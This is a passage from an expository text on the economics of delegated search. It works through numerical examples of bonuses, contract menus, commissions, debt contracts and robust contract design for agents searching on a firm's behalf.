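The middle factor compares the chance of a better state with the chance of this one, because the firm pays the extra rent in the better states but gets the extra search only in this one. The last factor measures how quickly a higher target becomes easier to reach as the field improves. If raising the target were equally hard in every state, it would create no extra rent and D would be zero.

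With two states and a probability g that the field is good, the agency cost for the bad field becomes

D = c × g/(1 − g) × (1 − H_good/H_bad)

Raising the target slightly above 0.57 adds only about 36% as many draws in a good field as in a bad one. If good and bad fields are equally likely, D is therefore about 0.013, and the firm should set the bad-field target as if each draw cost 0.033 instead of 0.02.

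In the best state, 1 − P(θ) is zero because no better state exists, so D is zero and the search is efficient. In every other state, D is positive and the recruiter stops too early. Since the best state is a single point in a continuous range, Ulbricht calls the search "almost surely inefficient."

The loss in a bad field depends heavily on how likely the firm thinks that field is:

| Probability of a good field | Best threshold in a bad field | Bad-field bonus |
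|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.086 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.070 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Above 99% | 0 | 0.020 |

Suppose the firm is fairly sure that the field is good. To get a better search when the field is bad, it would have to pay the agent extra rent when the field is good. It would then pay that rent nine times out of ten to improve the search one time in ten, so it accepts a poor search when the field is bad.

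In the last row, the firm asks for a single draw in a bad field and takes whoever turns up. This removes the rent completely, because a recruiter in a good field has no advantage when any candidate will do. Ulbricht shows that the firm asks for a single draw in a state whenever c plus the agency cost of the smallest positive target is at least the average value of a candidate. The firm still prefers one draw to none, because the average candidate is worth at least c.

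These single draws need not be rare. In Ulbricht's numerical illustration, θ is uniform between 0.1 and 4, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 − x)^(1/θ). The average candidate is then worth 0.09 in the worst state and 0.80 in the best. Under the condition above, the agent draws only once in roughly the worst fifth of states. In the best of these states, a firm searching for itself would keep searching until it found a candidate worth at least about 0.5.

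### Why one schedule for everyone costs more

Ulbricht proves that when a firm cannot observe the search, publishing one payment schedule without asking the agent about the field costs strictly more than offering a menu of schedules. A single schedule usually works as well as a menu when the agent's private information is the only problem.

Suppose the firm wants the thresholds of the best menu, 0.57 in a bad field and 0.80 in a good one, from a single schedule. It has to pay 0.070 for a candidate between 0.57 and 0.80, or nobody will search a bad field. But a recruiter in a good field who finds a candidate worth 0.60 can then collect 0.070 immediately. To keep them searching, the firm has to pay 0.10 more for a candidate above 0.80, or 0.170 in all. Under the menu, the same recruiter has already chosen the high target, so a candidate worth 0.60 earns them nothing, and 0.123 is enough for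 one above 0.80. The single schedule raises the rent from 0.023 to 0.070, and the firm keeps 0.673 instead of 0.696. Different thresholds would recover some but not all of this loss.

Recruiters and estate agents often work for a percentage. Ulbricht suggests that many of these arrangements resemble the menu, even though a percentage looks like a single schedule. A recruiter who charges a share of the first year's salary may begin by advising the firm on what salary to offer. Once they have fixed the salary, the percentage becomes a fixed sum for finding someone suitable, so giving the advice serves the same purpose as choosing from a menu. This reading fits only searches in which the price is settled early and the agent looks for quality, so it doesn't apply to an agent hired to get the highest price for a house.

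### The recruiter must choose before searching

The menu works only if the recruiter chooses a contract before seeing any candidates. Bajoori and Wirtz (2022), in *Optimal delegated search with learning and no monetary transfers*, make this point about a different menu, but it also applies to bonuses. If the recruiter can search secretly before choosing, the menu amounts to a single schedule that pays 0.070 for a candidate above 0.57 and 0.123 for one above 0.80.

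That schedule works badly in a good field. A recruiter holding a candidate worth 0.60 would gain only 0.053 by finding someone above 0.80. That happens one time in five, so another draw has an expected gain of 0.011, less than its cost of 0.02. The recruiter stops at 0.57 in both fields, and their rent in a good one doubles to 0.048. The firm's average return falls to 0.653, whereas a single bonus of 0.089 for passing 0.62 would have earned it 0.671. A firm that suspects the recruiter already has a few candidates should therefore not offer this menu.

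The firm has to stick to the menu as well. When the recruiter chooses the lower target, the firm learns that the field is bad and that 0.57 is too low. Both sides could then gain by agreeing on a target of 0.62 and a bonus slightly above 0.089. But a recruiter in a good field who expected this would call the field bad and wait for the better offer, which is worth at least 0.037 to them. The firm would again have to pay 0.037 for honesty instead of 0.023, so it would lose the benefit of having lowered the target. The problem doesn't arise when both sides know the field. In *Delegated Search*, Zorc, Tsetlin and colleagues study hidden search without private information about the field, and their optimal contract leaves the parties nothing to renegotiate.

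### Fields that can't be ranked

Ulbricht assumes that the states are ordered, so that raising the target always adds fewer draws in a better state. Further conditions ensure that the advantage of a better state shrinks fast enough as states improve, and that the likelihood of still better states does not make the targets jump irregularly. Some Beta and Pareto distributions satisfy the conditions on values.

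The cost of private information depends heavily on the ordering assumption. The good field could instead contain long shots, with one candidate in ten worth 1 and the rest worthless. Efficient search then means holding out for a candidate worth 1, which takes ten draws on average and costs 0.20, so it still earns 0.80. But a recruiter in this field also needs ten draws to find a candidate above 0.62, so the bad-field bonus of 0.089 no longer tempts them. The firm can offer a choice of two contracts, one paying 0.20 for a candidate above 0.80 and the other paying 0.089 for a candidate above 0.62. The recruiter picks the right contract in each state, searches efficiently and earns no rent. Private information is therefore expensive when one field is easier at every target, but may cost nothing when the fields differ mainly in risk.

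The rule that pay never falls as value rises also matters, because without it the firm could remove a good-field recruiter's reason to claim that the field is bad. It could write a bad-field contract that pays 0.089 only for a candidate worth between 0.62 and 0.80. An honest recruiter would lose nothing, since a bad field has no candidate worth more than 0.80. A recruiter in a good field would find a candidate in that range in only 18% of draws, at an average cost of 0.112, which is more than the contract pays.

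The rent in the example therefore depends on the recruiter being able to pass off a candidate worth 0.90 as one worth 0.80. A recruiter who can leave things off a CV can do this easily, but it is harder when an independent laboratory measures the result. Even with reliable measurement, the trick works less well if every value is possible in every state, because an honest recruiter would then have to reject the best candidates.

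### What the firm needs to know

The firm needs to know more to design the menu than to set a single bonus. It must know the cost of a draw, the distribution of values in each state and the odds of each state. Getting the odds wrong does fairly little harm, because the recruiter's choice doesn't depend on them. If the field were good 90% of the time, the menu designed for equal odds would earn 0.761, compared with 0.770 for the best menu.

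Mistakes about the distribution can be much worse. If values in the bad field reach only 0.75, the recruiter has to spend 0.084 on average to earn the 0.070 bonus, so they refuse the job. The menu leaves the recruiter no rent in the worst state, so it has no margin for error there. As with the single bonus, the firm should pay a little more than the formula requires.

Risk aversion is less of a problem in Ulbricht's model, because the recruiter puts in effort rather than money. Zorc and colleagues also derive a fixed bonus for a risk-averse agent when the odds are known. The agent can decide which candidates to deliver but can't control their exact values, so tying pay to those values only adds risk. However, their agent searches with its own money and may spend a lot before finding anyone. If the chance of meeting the target in a given period is too low, no bonus, however large, will persuade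 a risk-averse agent to try.

### When the firm can count offers but can't pay for results

A buyer can pay a bonus based on the value of what is found only if that value can be verified. Bajoori and Wirtz consider cases where it can't be, or where the searcher is on a fixed salary. An employee looks for the lowest price for an input and knows whether prices are high or low. The employee doesn't care about the price and wants to finish quickly, so they always prefer to report that prices are high and get a price limit that is easier to meet. The employer can't base pay on the result but can verify how many offers the employee has collected.

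The employer asks for a minimum number of offers whenever the employee reports high prices. In the paper's example, prices in a low market are 5, 10 or 20 with equal probability. The efficient rule in that market is to accept any price of 10 or less, which takes 1.5 offers on average to find. In a high market the lowest price is 20, and only one offer in ten is that low.

An employee who reported a high market when it was low could accept the first offer, since every price in a low market is 20 or less. Requiring two offers after such a report makes lying take longer than telling the truth. The requirement hardly matters in a high market, because finding a price of 20 takes about ten offers anyway. The employer's expected payoff is 29.6, compared with 29.7 under full information and 28.3 under the best single rule for both markets. Ulbricht's firm has to pay for honest reports, while this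 employer gets them by making the lie slower.

If the employer can count offers, reimbursing the employee for each one should in principle solve the whole problem. Bajoori and Wirtz doubt that it would in practice, because the contract works only if the payment exactly matches the cost of each search. An employee who receives slightly less still wants to stop at once, and one who receives slightly more never wants to stop and may make good offers look worse.

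### When a menu is no use

The agent can also receive private information during the search. In *Delegated Project Search* (Chen, Chen and Wan, 2018), the agent finds a series of projects through hidden effort, and a new private shock affects the output of each one. If the agent's expected wealth is high enough, the hidden effort causes no inefficiency beyond what the private shocks cause. In Ulbricht's model, by contrast, the problems caused by hidden search and private information worsen each other even when the agent has unlimited cash.

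In *Brave New Data*, Zou (2026) studies an expert who has a private estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. The expert reports this estimate to the buyer, then secretly chooses whether to look for proof that the claim is true or proof that it is false, and how hard to look. Zou shows that the buyer can do no better than to pay fixed rewards for proof that don't depend on the report. The buyer still uses the report to decide what to do if no proof arrives.

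The difference comes from whether the agent most able to succeed is also the one whose success the principal values most. In Ulbricht's model, a better field makes a high target both easier for the recruiter to reach and more valuable to the firm, so the firm wants the recruiter who can best reach the high target to pursue it. In Zou's model, an expert who already thinks the claim is true has the best chance of proving it, but that proof is worth least to a buyer who would have believed the claim anyway. The buyer would therefore prefer to offer a more doubtful expert a larger reward for proof, but to keep reports honest, it must offer the more confident expert at least as much. The best compromise is to offer them both the same reward.

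## When the options differ and the agent chooses which to examine

In the last two sections, every draw came from the same distribution, so a badly designed contract could only make the agent stop searching too early or too late. When options differ in cost and risk, the payment rule also affects which option the agent examines first, and after a wrong first choice the agent may stop before reaching the best one.

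Suppose a firm hires an agent to find a product to license, and two are available. Product A costs the agent 1 to examine and is worth 10 to the firm for certain. Product B costs 5 to examine and is worth 40 with probability one quarter, and nothing otherwise. The agent must examine a product before delivering it.

The index is 9 for A and 20 for B, so by Weitzman's rule the agent should examine B first and take A only if B is worthless. On average, that plan yields 17.5 and costs 5.75, for a surplus of 11.75. Taking A straight away gives a surplus of only 9.

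Under a commission α, the agent's own index is 10α − 1 for A and 40α − 20 for B. The agent examines B first only if α is at least 19/30, or about 63%. From 10% up to that rate, they examine A and stop, because B is then worth less to them than the commission they already have from A. Below 10%, they examine nothing. The firm's best commission is therefore 10%, which leaves it 9.

A commission makes the agent act as if every cost were larger by the same factor. This lowers the index of long shots most, because they have a high cost per success. B's cost per success is 20, while A's is 1. At a commission of 50%, the agent acts as if these costs were 40 and 2, so B's index falls from 20 to zero and A's only from 9 to 8. A commission therefore makes the agent favour cheap, safe options, in addition to stopping the search too soon.

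| What the firm pays | What the agent examines | Firm keeps | Agent's rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% commission | A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 63.3% commission | B, then A if B fails | 6.42 | 5.33 | 11.75 |
| 20 for a value of 40 only | B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything above 9 (debt) | B, then A if B fails | 9 | 2.75 | 11.75 |
| 63.3% of value above 8.42 | B, then A if B fails | 11.75 | 0 | 11.75 |

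Under the debt contract, the agent examines the products in the right order, but the same debt level applies to both. If the firm raised it above 9, the agent would no longer examine A after B had failed. A commission above a hurdle does better here because it happens to pay exactly 1 for a value of 10 and 20 for a value of 40. A straight line can always pass through two points, but with a third product it would usually miss one of the three.

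### A separate hurdle for each option

The firm can instead give each product its own hurdle, equal to that product's index. It pays 40 − 20 = 20 for a successful B and 10 − 9 = 1 for A. Examining B then earns the agent 5 on average and examining A earns 1, just enough to cover the cost of each examination. The firm keeps 20 a quarter of the time and 9 otherwise, or 11.75 on average.

Hoefer and colleagues use this contract to show that a principal loses nothing by delegating to an agent who cares only about pay. It works for any number of independent options, as long as pay can depend on both which option the agent delivers and its value.

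In the proof, the agent receives the excess of each option's value over its index. By the definition of the index, the agent then breaks even on every option, so they don't mind the order and can follow the one the firm prefers. Once an option pays something, the agent stops, because nothing still unexamined is worth more than zero to them. The firm wants to stop then too, since the option's value exceeds its own index and every remaining index is no higher. If no option pays, the agent is willing to keep going and to hand over the best option found.

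The weak point is the agent's indifference. With identical draws, it affected only whether the agent kept searching and what they delivered after a failure. Here it also affects the order in which they examine the options. An agent who happened to start with A would collect 1 and stop, and the firm would keep 9.

Overpaying a little, which was sensible for a single bonus, can make this worse. If the firm pays 2 for A instead of 1, A's index rises to 1 while B's stays at zero. The agent then examines A first and stops, leaving the firm with 8. The firm has to overpay by a larger margin for the options that should come first.

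Ezra and colleagues settle ties by giving the agent a small share of the principal's profit, and that share has this property. If the firm adds 1% of what it would otherwise keep to the agent's pay, the agent's indices become 0.20 for B and 0.09 for A. These are a hundredth of the true indices, so they rank the products correctly. The firm gives up about 0.12.

To set the hurdles, the firm must know what each option costs to examine and how likely each value is. If examining B really costs 6, a payment of 20 doesn't cover it, so the agent skips B and the firm is back to 9. A firm that doesn't know what options the agent has can't write this contract.

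### When the value doesn't reveal the option

The firm could write the contract for A and B without naming either, because only A can be worth 10 and only B can be worth 40. Naming the options matters when different options can turn out to be equally valuable.

Suppose product C replaces A, costs 15 to examine and is worth 40 half the time. The agent spends an average of 20 per success on B and 30 per success on C, so the right payments for a success are 20 for B and 30 for C. The agent tries B first, and the firm keeps 8.75 on average. If pay can depend only on the value, the firm must pay the same for a success from either product. If it pays 20, the agent never examines C, and the firm keeps 5 on average. If it pays 30, the agent will examine both, but the firm pays 10 more than necessary whenever B succeeds and keeps 6.25 on average.

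The identity of the option therefore has to be verifiable too. An agent who succeeds with B would like to present it as C and collect the extra 10. This is hard with a house, which has an address, but much easier with an idea, which the agent can say came from the more difficult line of research.

### When the agent can recommend an option unseen

Hoefer and colleagues also assume that the agent can deliver only an option the agent has examined. Postl (2004), in *Delegated Search: Procedure Matters*, studies a principal who must choose between two alternatives and observes only the payoff of the one chosen. The agent can examine one alternative, invent a finding about the other, and claim the cost of examining both.

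In a simple example, two products are each worth 1 or nothing with equal probability, and each costs 0.05 to examine. The efficient plan is to examine one, take it if it is good, and otherwise take the other without examining it. This plan yields a good product three times in four, for an expected surplus of 0.70.

If the agent could deliver only examined products, a bonus of 0.10 per success would cover the costs. But an agent who can recommend a product unseen earns 0.05 on average from that bonus. Examining one first would add only 0.025 to their expected pay, which is less than the 0.05 the examination costs. The firm has to double the bonus to 0.20 to get the agent to examine a product, and the agent then receives 0.15 on average.

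In this example, a firm that could charge the agent for failures would recover the extra 0.10 and still get the efficient search. Postl finds that the first best is attainable under a certain condition. When that condition fails, there may be an efficiency loss even though the principal captures the entire surplus, so rent can't explain the loss.

### When the agent prefers some options

Hoefer and colleagues give the example of a property agent who may receive a separate payment for selling particular houses. In most contract problems, the principal could subtract such a benefit from the cost of the action. That doesn't work for a search, because the agent bears the cost of every option examined but benefits only from the one delivered.

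In the example of products A and B, suppose A's owner pays the agent 5 if the firm licenses A. The agent now examines A without payment from the firm, which gets 10. A's index for the agent is 5 − 1 = 4. To get the agent to examine B first, the firm must raise B's index to 4 as well, by paying 24 for a successful B instead of 20. This is worthwhile because the firm then keeps 16 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, or 11.5 on average.

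The agent's preference causes more trouble if A is unreliable. Suppose A succeeds only half the time and its owner pays 8 when the firm licenses it, which makes A's index 6. If the firm lets the agent try A first and then B if A fails, it makes the usual payment of 20 and keeps 7.5. Having the agent try B first would raise the combined surplus of firm and agent from 10.5 to 11, but it requires paying 26 per success and leaves the firm 7.25, so the firm doesn't do it. When A goes first, it fails half the time, and the agent then examines B for the lower payment.

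These are cases of what Hoefer and colleagues call binary boxes, options that contain either one prize or nothing. For such options they give a simple method of finding the best contract:

1. If the agent wouldn't examine an option unpaid, set the payment just high enough that they would.
2. Rank the options by the agent's resulting index.
3. Go down the ranking. For each option, either leave the payment alone or raise it until the option's index matches that of one already considered, whichever earns the firm most.

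The method is fast because the firm never has to reorder options it has already placed. Twenty options require about 200 comparisons, although they can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways.

When each option has more than one possible prize, the best contract can look odd. Hoefer and colleagues consider identical options in which only one prize has value to the firm, though the agent may value others. Suppose there are ten options, each costing 0.10 to examine. Each has a 10% chance of a prize worth 2 to the firm and nothing to the agent, and a 10% chance of a prize worth 2 to the agent and nothing to the firm. Otherwise it is empty.

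The agent searches without pay here, hoping to find their own prize. If they find the firm's prize first, a payment of 1 is enough to make them stop, and the firm keeps 1. If the firm offers nothing, the agent carries on and delivers the firm's prize only if their own never turns up. With k options left, the chance that it never turns up is 0.9ᵏ, so the firm expects 2 × 0.9ᵏ. This is less than 1 when at least seven options remain and more than 1 when fewer do.

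The firm should therefore pay 1 for its prize if it comes from one of the first three options, and nothing if it comes from the other seven, although all ten are identical. Paying slightly more than 1 ensures that the agent starts with those three and stops on a success. Hoefer and colleagues prove that there is always a best contract with at most two such phases and a single payment in each, so the firm can find it by trying every combination. It is not known whether a fast method exists for agents with preferences in general.

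### When pay can depend only on the outcome

When pay can depend on which option the agent presents, and the agent cares only about pay, the firm can find the best contract by solving one equation per option. If pay can depend only on the outcome, a payment for one outcome changes the agent's return from every option that might produce it. Ezra and colleagues study this second case, in which the agent may try several approaches and presents the best result, like a data scientist who tests many models and shows the client one.

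The firm can still find the best commission by trying only the rates at which the agent's behaviour changes. As the rate rises, each option's index rises along a line that gets steeper at certain points, because low values stop counting towards the index. The agent changes plan only at rates where two options' indexes cross, where an index crosses the agent's pay for some outcome, or where an option first becomes worth examining.

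For A and B there are four rates to check. A becomes worth examining at 10% and B at 50%, though at 50% an agent who has already found A ignores B. The indices of A and B cross at 63.3%, and at 66.7% B is worth examining even after the agent has found A. The firm keeps 9 at 10%, 5 at 50%, 6.42 at 63.3% and 5.83 at 66.7%, so 10% is best. With n options and m possible outcomes, the number of crossings grows no faster than n²m. Twenty options, each with a small chance of a single prize, give fewer than 600 rates to check.

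Ezra and colleagues extend the idea to contracts that set a separate payment for each outcome. A contract is a point in a space with one dimension per outcome, and the boundaries where the agent's behaviour may change divide that space into regions. The best contract lies at a corner where boundaries meet. Checking the corners is fast when the number of outcomes is fixed, but the number of corners rises very quickly as outcomes are added. They leave open whether there is a method that stays fast as the number of outcomes grows.

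### How much a commission can lose

In the example of A and B, the best commission earns the firm 77% of what the best contract would, but in other cases it can do far worse. Consider three products with certain values of 1, 10 and 100, which cost 0, 8 and 97 to examine, so their surpluses are 1, 2 and 3. A firm that pays 97 for the third product and nothing for the others keeps 3.

The agent chooses the second product over the first only if their commission on the extra 9 in value covers the extra 8 in cost. That requires a rate of 89%, which leaves the firm 1.11. Getting the agent to choose the third requires 99%, which also leaves 1.11. If the pattern continues to ten products, the best contract earns the firm 10, while the best commission still earns it about 1.11. Hoefer and colleagues use a construction of this type from Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen to show that the loss can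 grow in proportion to the number of options.

This example needs a new outcome for every option. Ezra and colleagues show that the loss can grow just as fast with only three outcomes: failure and two kinds of success, each worth 1 to the firm. Each option on their list is twice as likely to succeed as the one before, but the later ones cost almost 1 per success. A commission high enough to make the agent try a late option therefore leaves the firm very little from any success.

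The better contract pays different amounts for the two kinds of success. In each option, the chance of the first kind equals the cost of trying the option, so a payment of 1 for that kind covers the cost on average. The firm pays almost nothing for the second kind and keeps nearly all its value. With ten options, the firm earns about 3.1 times as much as it would with the best commission, and with twenty, about 5.8 times as much.

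The example is contrived, since the two kinds of success have to occur in exactly the right proportions. If a court couldn't distinguish them, the firm could set only one payment for success, which is a commission, and the gap would disappear. The commission loses so much here because it ignores useful information. In the example with three products, it loses because pay has to be proportional to value.

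### Correlated options

So far, the agent has learned nothing about the other options when one fails. In practice, two lists of candidates may contain the same people, and two research approaches may rest on the same doubtful assumption. Ezra and colleagues prove that when options are correlated, even approximating the best contract is NP-hard.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

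The proof needs only two outcomes, success worth 1 and failure worth nothing. The agent's plan is then a list of options to try until one succeeds, because the agent sees only failures before a success. The problem is hard because the options can overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations and many options that each succeed in ten of them. Some set of 100 options may cover every situation without overlap, or any 100 options may overlap so much that they cover at most about 63% of the situations. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard in general.

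Suppose each option costs about 0.015 to try. If the perfect set exists, an agent who works through it always succeeds, trying 50.5 options on average at a total cost of 0.75. A payment of 0.75 is therefore enough, and the firm keeps 0.25. If no such set exists, later attempts too often repeat earlier failures, and searching these options costs the agent more than he can expect to earn from any payment up to 1.

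Now add a safe option that always succeeds but costs 0.99. The firm's choice comes down to two payments:

| Payment for success | Firm keeps if the perfect set exists | Firm keeps if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A firm that can't tell which case it is in either risks getting nothing or settles for what may be only 4% of the best payoff. Raising the cost of the safe option towards 1 makes that percentage as small as one likes. A fast method that guaranteed any fixed share of the best payoff would have to choose a lower payment in the first case than in the second, so its choice would reveal which case holds. Using a commission doesn't make the problem easier, because with two outcomes every sensible contract is a commission.

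This result is about the worst case, and a firm with five correlated options can try all the possibilities. The model also assumes the agent always finds their best plan. But Chawla and coauthors showed in 2020 that even the searcher's own problem can be NP-hard to approximate when options are correlated, so a real agent may not respond to a contract as the theory predicts.

### Delivering several options at once

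An investment firm usually wants a portfolio, with limits on which investments it can combine. *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* studies the best commission when these limits form a matroid. A matroid is a type of rule about which sets are allowed. It lets the searcher build the best set by repeatedly adding the most valuable item that still fits. Examples include a limit of five investments, or nested limits for sectors and industries. Another is a rule against buying a link between two towns that the firm's existing links already connect.

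The agent's plan is still almost as simple as Weitzman's. The agent computes an index for each investment from their share of its value, then goes through the investments in order of index, considering each one if it still fits. As before, the firm can list the rates at which this plan changes. But it becomes difficult to calculate how much the firm would earn at each rate, because that depends on how likely an investment is to still be usable when the agent reaches it.

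In the towns example, an expensive link is worth surveying only if the links already chosen leave its two ends unconnected. The firm must therefore calculate the chance that a network with unreliable links connects two points, a well-known problem in engineering. *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* proves that finding the best commission is essentially equivalent to solving this reliability problem, provided that the firm may add duplicates of some investments. Both problems are easy when the constraint is a limit on the total number of investments or a set of nested limits. For networks they are #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

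An approximate answer is sometimes much easier to get. If the investments contribute roughly similar amounts to expected value, the firm can simulate the agent's search many times at each candidate rate and choose the rate with the highest average return. Simulation is unreliable when a rare combination of failures leads the agent to an enormously valuable investment, because the firm might run thousands of simulations without that combination occurring.

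## When the principal does not know what options the agent has

Firms often hire an agent because they have no list of the options, so they can't set a separate hurdle for each one. Durandard and colleagues study a firm that knows only one of the projects its agent could examine. The agent may have any number of others, and the firm doesn't know what they cost or might be worth.

Suppose the known project is again product B, which costs the agent 5 to examine and is worth 40 with probability one quarter and nothing otherwise. Its surplus is 5 and its index is 20.

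The firm has no odds to average over, so it judges a contract by its worst case. If the contract pays t(x) for a value of x, and S is the full set of projects the agent has, then

guarantee = the lowest value of E[x − t(x)] over every set S that contains B

For each S, the agent searches in whatever way earns them the most. The firm wants the contract with the highest guarantee.

No contract can guarantee the firm more than 5, because the agent might have nothing except B. In that case, the search creates a surplus of at most 5, and the firm can't get more than the whole surplus because the agent won't work at a loss. The remaining question is whether any contract guarantees the firm 5 whatever else the agent has.

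### A poor option that ends the search

A commission of 50% pays the agent 20 for a success with B, which on average just covers the cost of examining it. If B is the only project, the firm gets 5 on average. Suppose the agent also has a free option worth 1, which would earn them 0.50. A success with B would then add only 19.50 to their pay, or 4.875 on average, and examining B costs 5. The agent therefore delivers the free option, and the firm gets 0.50. If the free option were worth 0.10, the firm would get only 0.05. The option's value can be arbitrarily close to zero, so this commission guarantees the firm nothing.

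A higher commission gives the agent a reason to go on. At a rate α, an agent holding something worth less than 40 − 20/α still examines B. The firm's guarantee is therefore

(1 − α) × the smaller of 10 and 40 − 20/α

The 10 is the average value of B, and the firm gets its share of that value if the agent examines B. The other term is the lowest value at which the agent would skip B. At a commission of two-thirds, both terms equal 10 and the firm is guaranteed an average of 3.33, and no other commission guarantees more.

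Under a debt contract at 20, the free option worth 1 earns the agent nothing. The agent loses nothing on average by examining B, so they examine it. The firm keeps 20 if B succeeds and takes the free option if B fails, which gives it 5.75 on average. Durandard and colleagues prove that debt at the known project's index always reaches the cap. If the agent stops with an option that pays them something, its value is above 20 and the firm keeps 20 of it. If the agent has found no such option, they are willing to examine B, which brings the firm at least 5 on average.

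### All the contracts that reach the cap

Debt at 20 isn't the only contract that guarantees 5. Durandard and colleagues characterise the whole set with two conditions. Write c for the known project's cost, s for its surplus and x₀ for its uncertain value:

- **Payment limit:** t(x) ≤ max(x − s, 0) for every x
- **No rent on the known project:** E[t(x₀)] = c

In the example, the agent earns nothing for a value of 5 or less, the firm keeps at least 5 of any higher value, and a success with B pays exactly 20.

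To see that a contract must meet both conditions, first suppose the agent has only B. The firm gets the full 5 only if the agent examines B and earns no rent, so average pay must equal c. Now suppose the agent also has a free option with a certain value y, and t(y) is positive. Examining B only breaks even for an agent with nothing else to deliver, so it loses money for one who can already collect t(y). The agent therefore delivers y, and the firm gets y − t(y). For the guarantee to hold, this must be at least s whenever t(y) is positive, which is the payment limit.

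Conversely, any contract that meets both conditions guarantees the firm s, whatever set of projects the agent has. B's index, calculated from the agent's pay, is zero, so the agent loses nothing by leaving B until after every other project they find worth examining. If one of the others pays, the agent stops, and the payment limit leaves the firm at least s. If none does, the agent examines B without having secured any pay. The firm then expects at least E[x₀ − t(x₀)], which equals s because average pay equals c. The firm therefore gets at least s on average in both cases.

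The proof also shows that limited liability doesn't reduce the guarantee. If the agent could pay the firm, selling the agent the search for 5 would bring the firm exactly 5. Limited liability can still reduce the total surplus. Suppose the agent also has product A, which costs 1 to examine and is certain to be worth 10. An agent who bought the search would examine B, then A if B failed, and would keep 6.75 after paying the firm. Under debt at 20, the agent doesn't examine A.

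### Why a single choice favours commissions

Economists had earlier reached a different answer for an agent who makes one choice instead of searching. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) also studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and assumes the worst about the rest. The agent picks one action, and the principal pays based on the result. In this setting, a commission gives the principal the best guarantee.

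Carroll's example is a contract that pays the agent one-third of the output. Suppose some known action would earn the agent 400. Any unknown action the agent prefers must also earn them at least 400. The principal always gets twice what the agent is paid, so the principal can count on at least 800. The principal knows only a minimum for the agent's payoff, but a fixed share of the output turns that into a minimum for the principal's payoff too.

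The proof that no contract gives the principal a better guarantee than a commission is geometric. A contract's pay, plotted against output, forms a curve. An unknown action can be any gamble over outputs, so its average output and average pay can lie anywhere in the region formed by joining points on the curve with straight lines. The principal's worst case lies on the edge of that region, where the agent earns just as much as from the known action. A contract that follows the straight line touching the region at that point pays at least as much as the original for every output. The known action is therefore worth at least as much to the agent, and the principal's guarantee is no lower. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can drop it without changing what the agent does, which leaves a commission.

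If B were the known action in Carroll's model, the agent would earn 10α − 5 from it under a commission of α, and the firm's guarantee would be (1 − α)/α times that amount. The guarantee is highest at a commission of about 71%, where it is only 0.86. Debt at 20 would guarantee nothing.

An example with one gamble shows why. Suppose the agent has a free option that has a 1% chance of being worth 21 and is otherwise worthless. Under debt at 20, the agent earns 0.01 from it on average, slightly more than the zero they expect from B. An agent who can make only one choice takes the gamble, and the firm gets 0.20 on average. An agent who can search tries the gamble first and examines B in the 99% of cases where the gamble fails, so the firm gets 5.15 on average.

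Debt encourages gambling because the agent keeps all the gain from a high value and bears none of the shortfall from a low one. In a single choice, the gamble replaces the known project, but in a search, a failed gamble leaves the agent with nothing, so they go on to the known project. A successful gamble gives the firm 20. The danger in a search comes from a safe, mediocre option, and debt stops the agent from profiting from it.

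This argument holds only if a failed attempt costs the firm nothing and leaves the known project available. A firm that is funding a single factory, or whose market will close while the agent pursues projects that are unlikely to succeed, is closer to Carroll's principal.

Carroll's result also covers only non-random contracts. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best commission is above zero, the principal can raise the guarantee by choosing the commission at random. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) finds that the improvement can be arbitrarily large, even if the principal knows only one non-trivial action. A firm that delegates a search gains nothing from randomizing, because debt already reaches the cap of 5, which also applies to random contracts.

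### Choosing among contracts with the same guarantee

Since many contracts guarantee 5, the firm can choose between them according to what it suspects the agent has. Three of them show the range:

- **Pure debt** pays everything above 20.
- **Debt plus a share** pays, for example, 63.3% of the value above 8.42.
- **Capped pay** pays everything above 5, up to a maximum of 20.

Each contract pays 20 for a value of 40 and stays within the payment limit. The table shows what the firm gets on average when the agent has an option besides B. The long shot is worth 100 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise.

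| What else the agent has | Pure debt | Debt plus a share | Capped pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A free option worth 1 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Product A | 5 | 11.75 | 5 |
| A long shot that costs 1 to examine | 6.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| A long shot that costs 5 to examine | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5 |
| A long shot that costs 7 to examine | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |

Capped pay is best if the agent may find something very valuable at little cost, because the firm keeps 80 of the 100. But the agent then earns too little from a success to try the long shots that cost 5 or 7. Pure debt suits a firm that thinks the best finds are costly to reach, because it is the only one of the three contracts that makes the most expensive long shot worth examining for the agent. The firm keeps only 20 if that long shot succeeds.

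A contract that combines debt with a share does well in intermediate cases, and the firm can set its terms to suit what it suspects about the agent's options. The contract here is the same one that gave the firm the whole surplus from products A and B in the last section, so a firm that suspects the agent has product A can use it and still count on 5 if it is wrong.

### Two known projects, or two agents

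If the firm knows that the agent has both A and B, the cap rises to 11.75, but no contract can guarantee that much. To get the full 11.75, the firm would have to pay 1 for a value of 10 and 20 for a value of 40. An agent with a free option worth 10 would then deliver it, earn 1 and never examine B, leaving the firm with 9.

To make that agent go on to B, the firm has to pay 21 for a value of 40. It then keeps 19 a quarter of the time and 9 otherwise, for an average of 11.5, which is the best possible guarantee. If it pays less than 1 for A, the agent won't examine A, and if it pays less than 21 for B, an agent with a free option worth 10 will stop searching. One contract that achieves this guarantee pays everything above 9, up to a maximum of 1, until the value reaches 20, and everything above 19 after that. The simple rule of using debt at the index therefore depends on the firm knowing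 of only one project. If the firm ignored B and used debt at 9, it would be guaranteed only 9.

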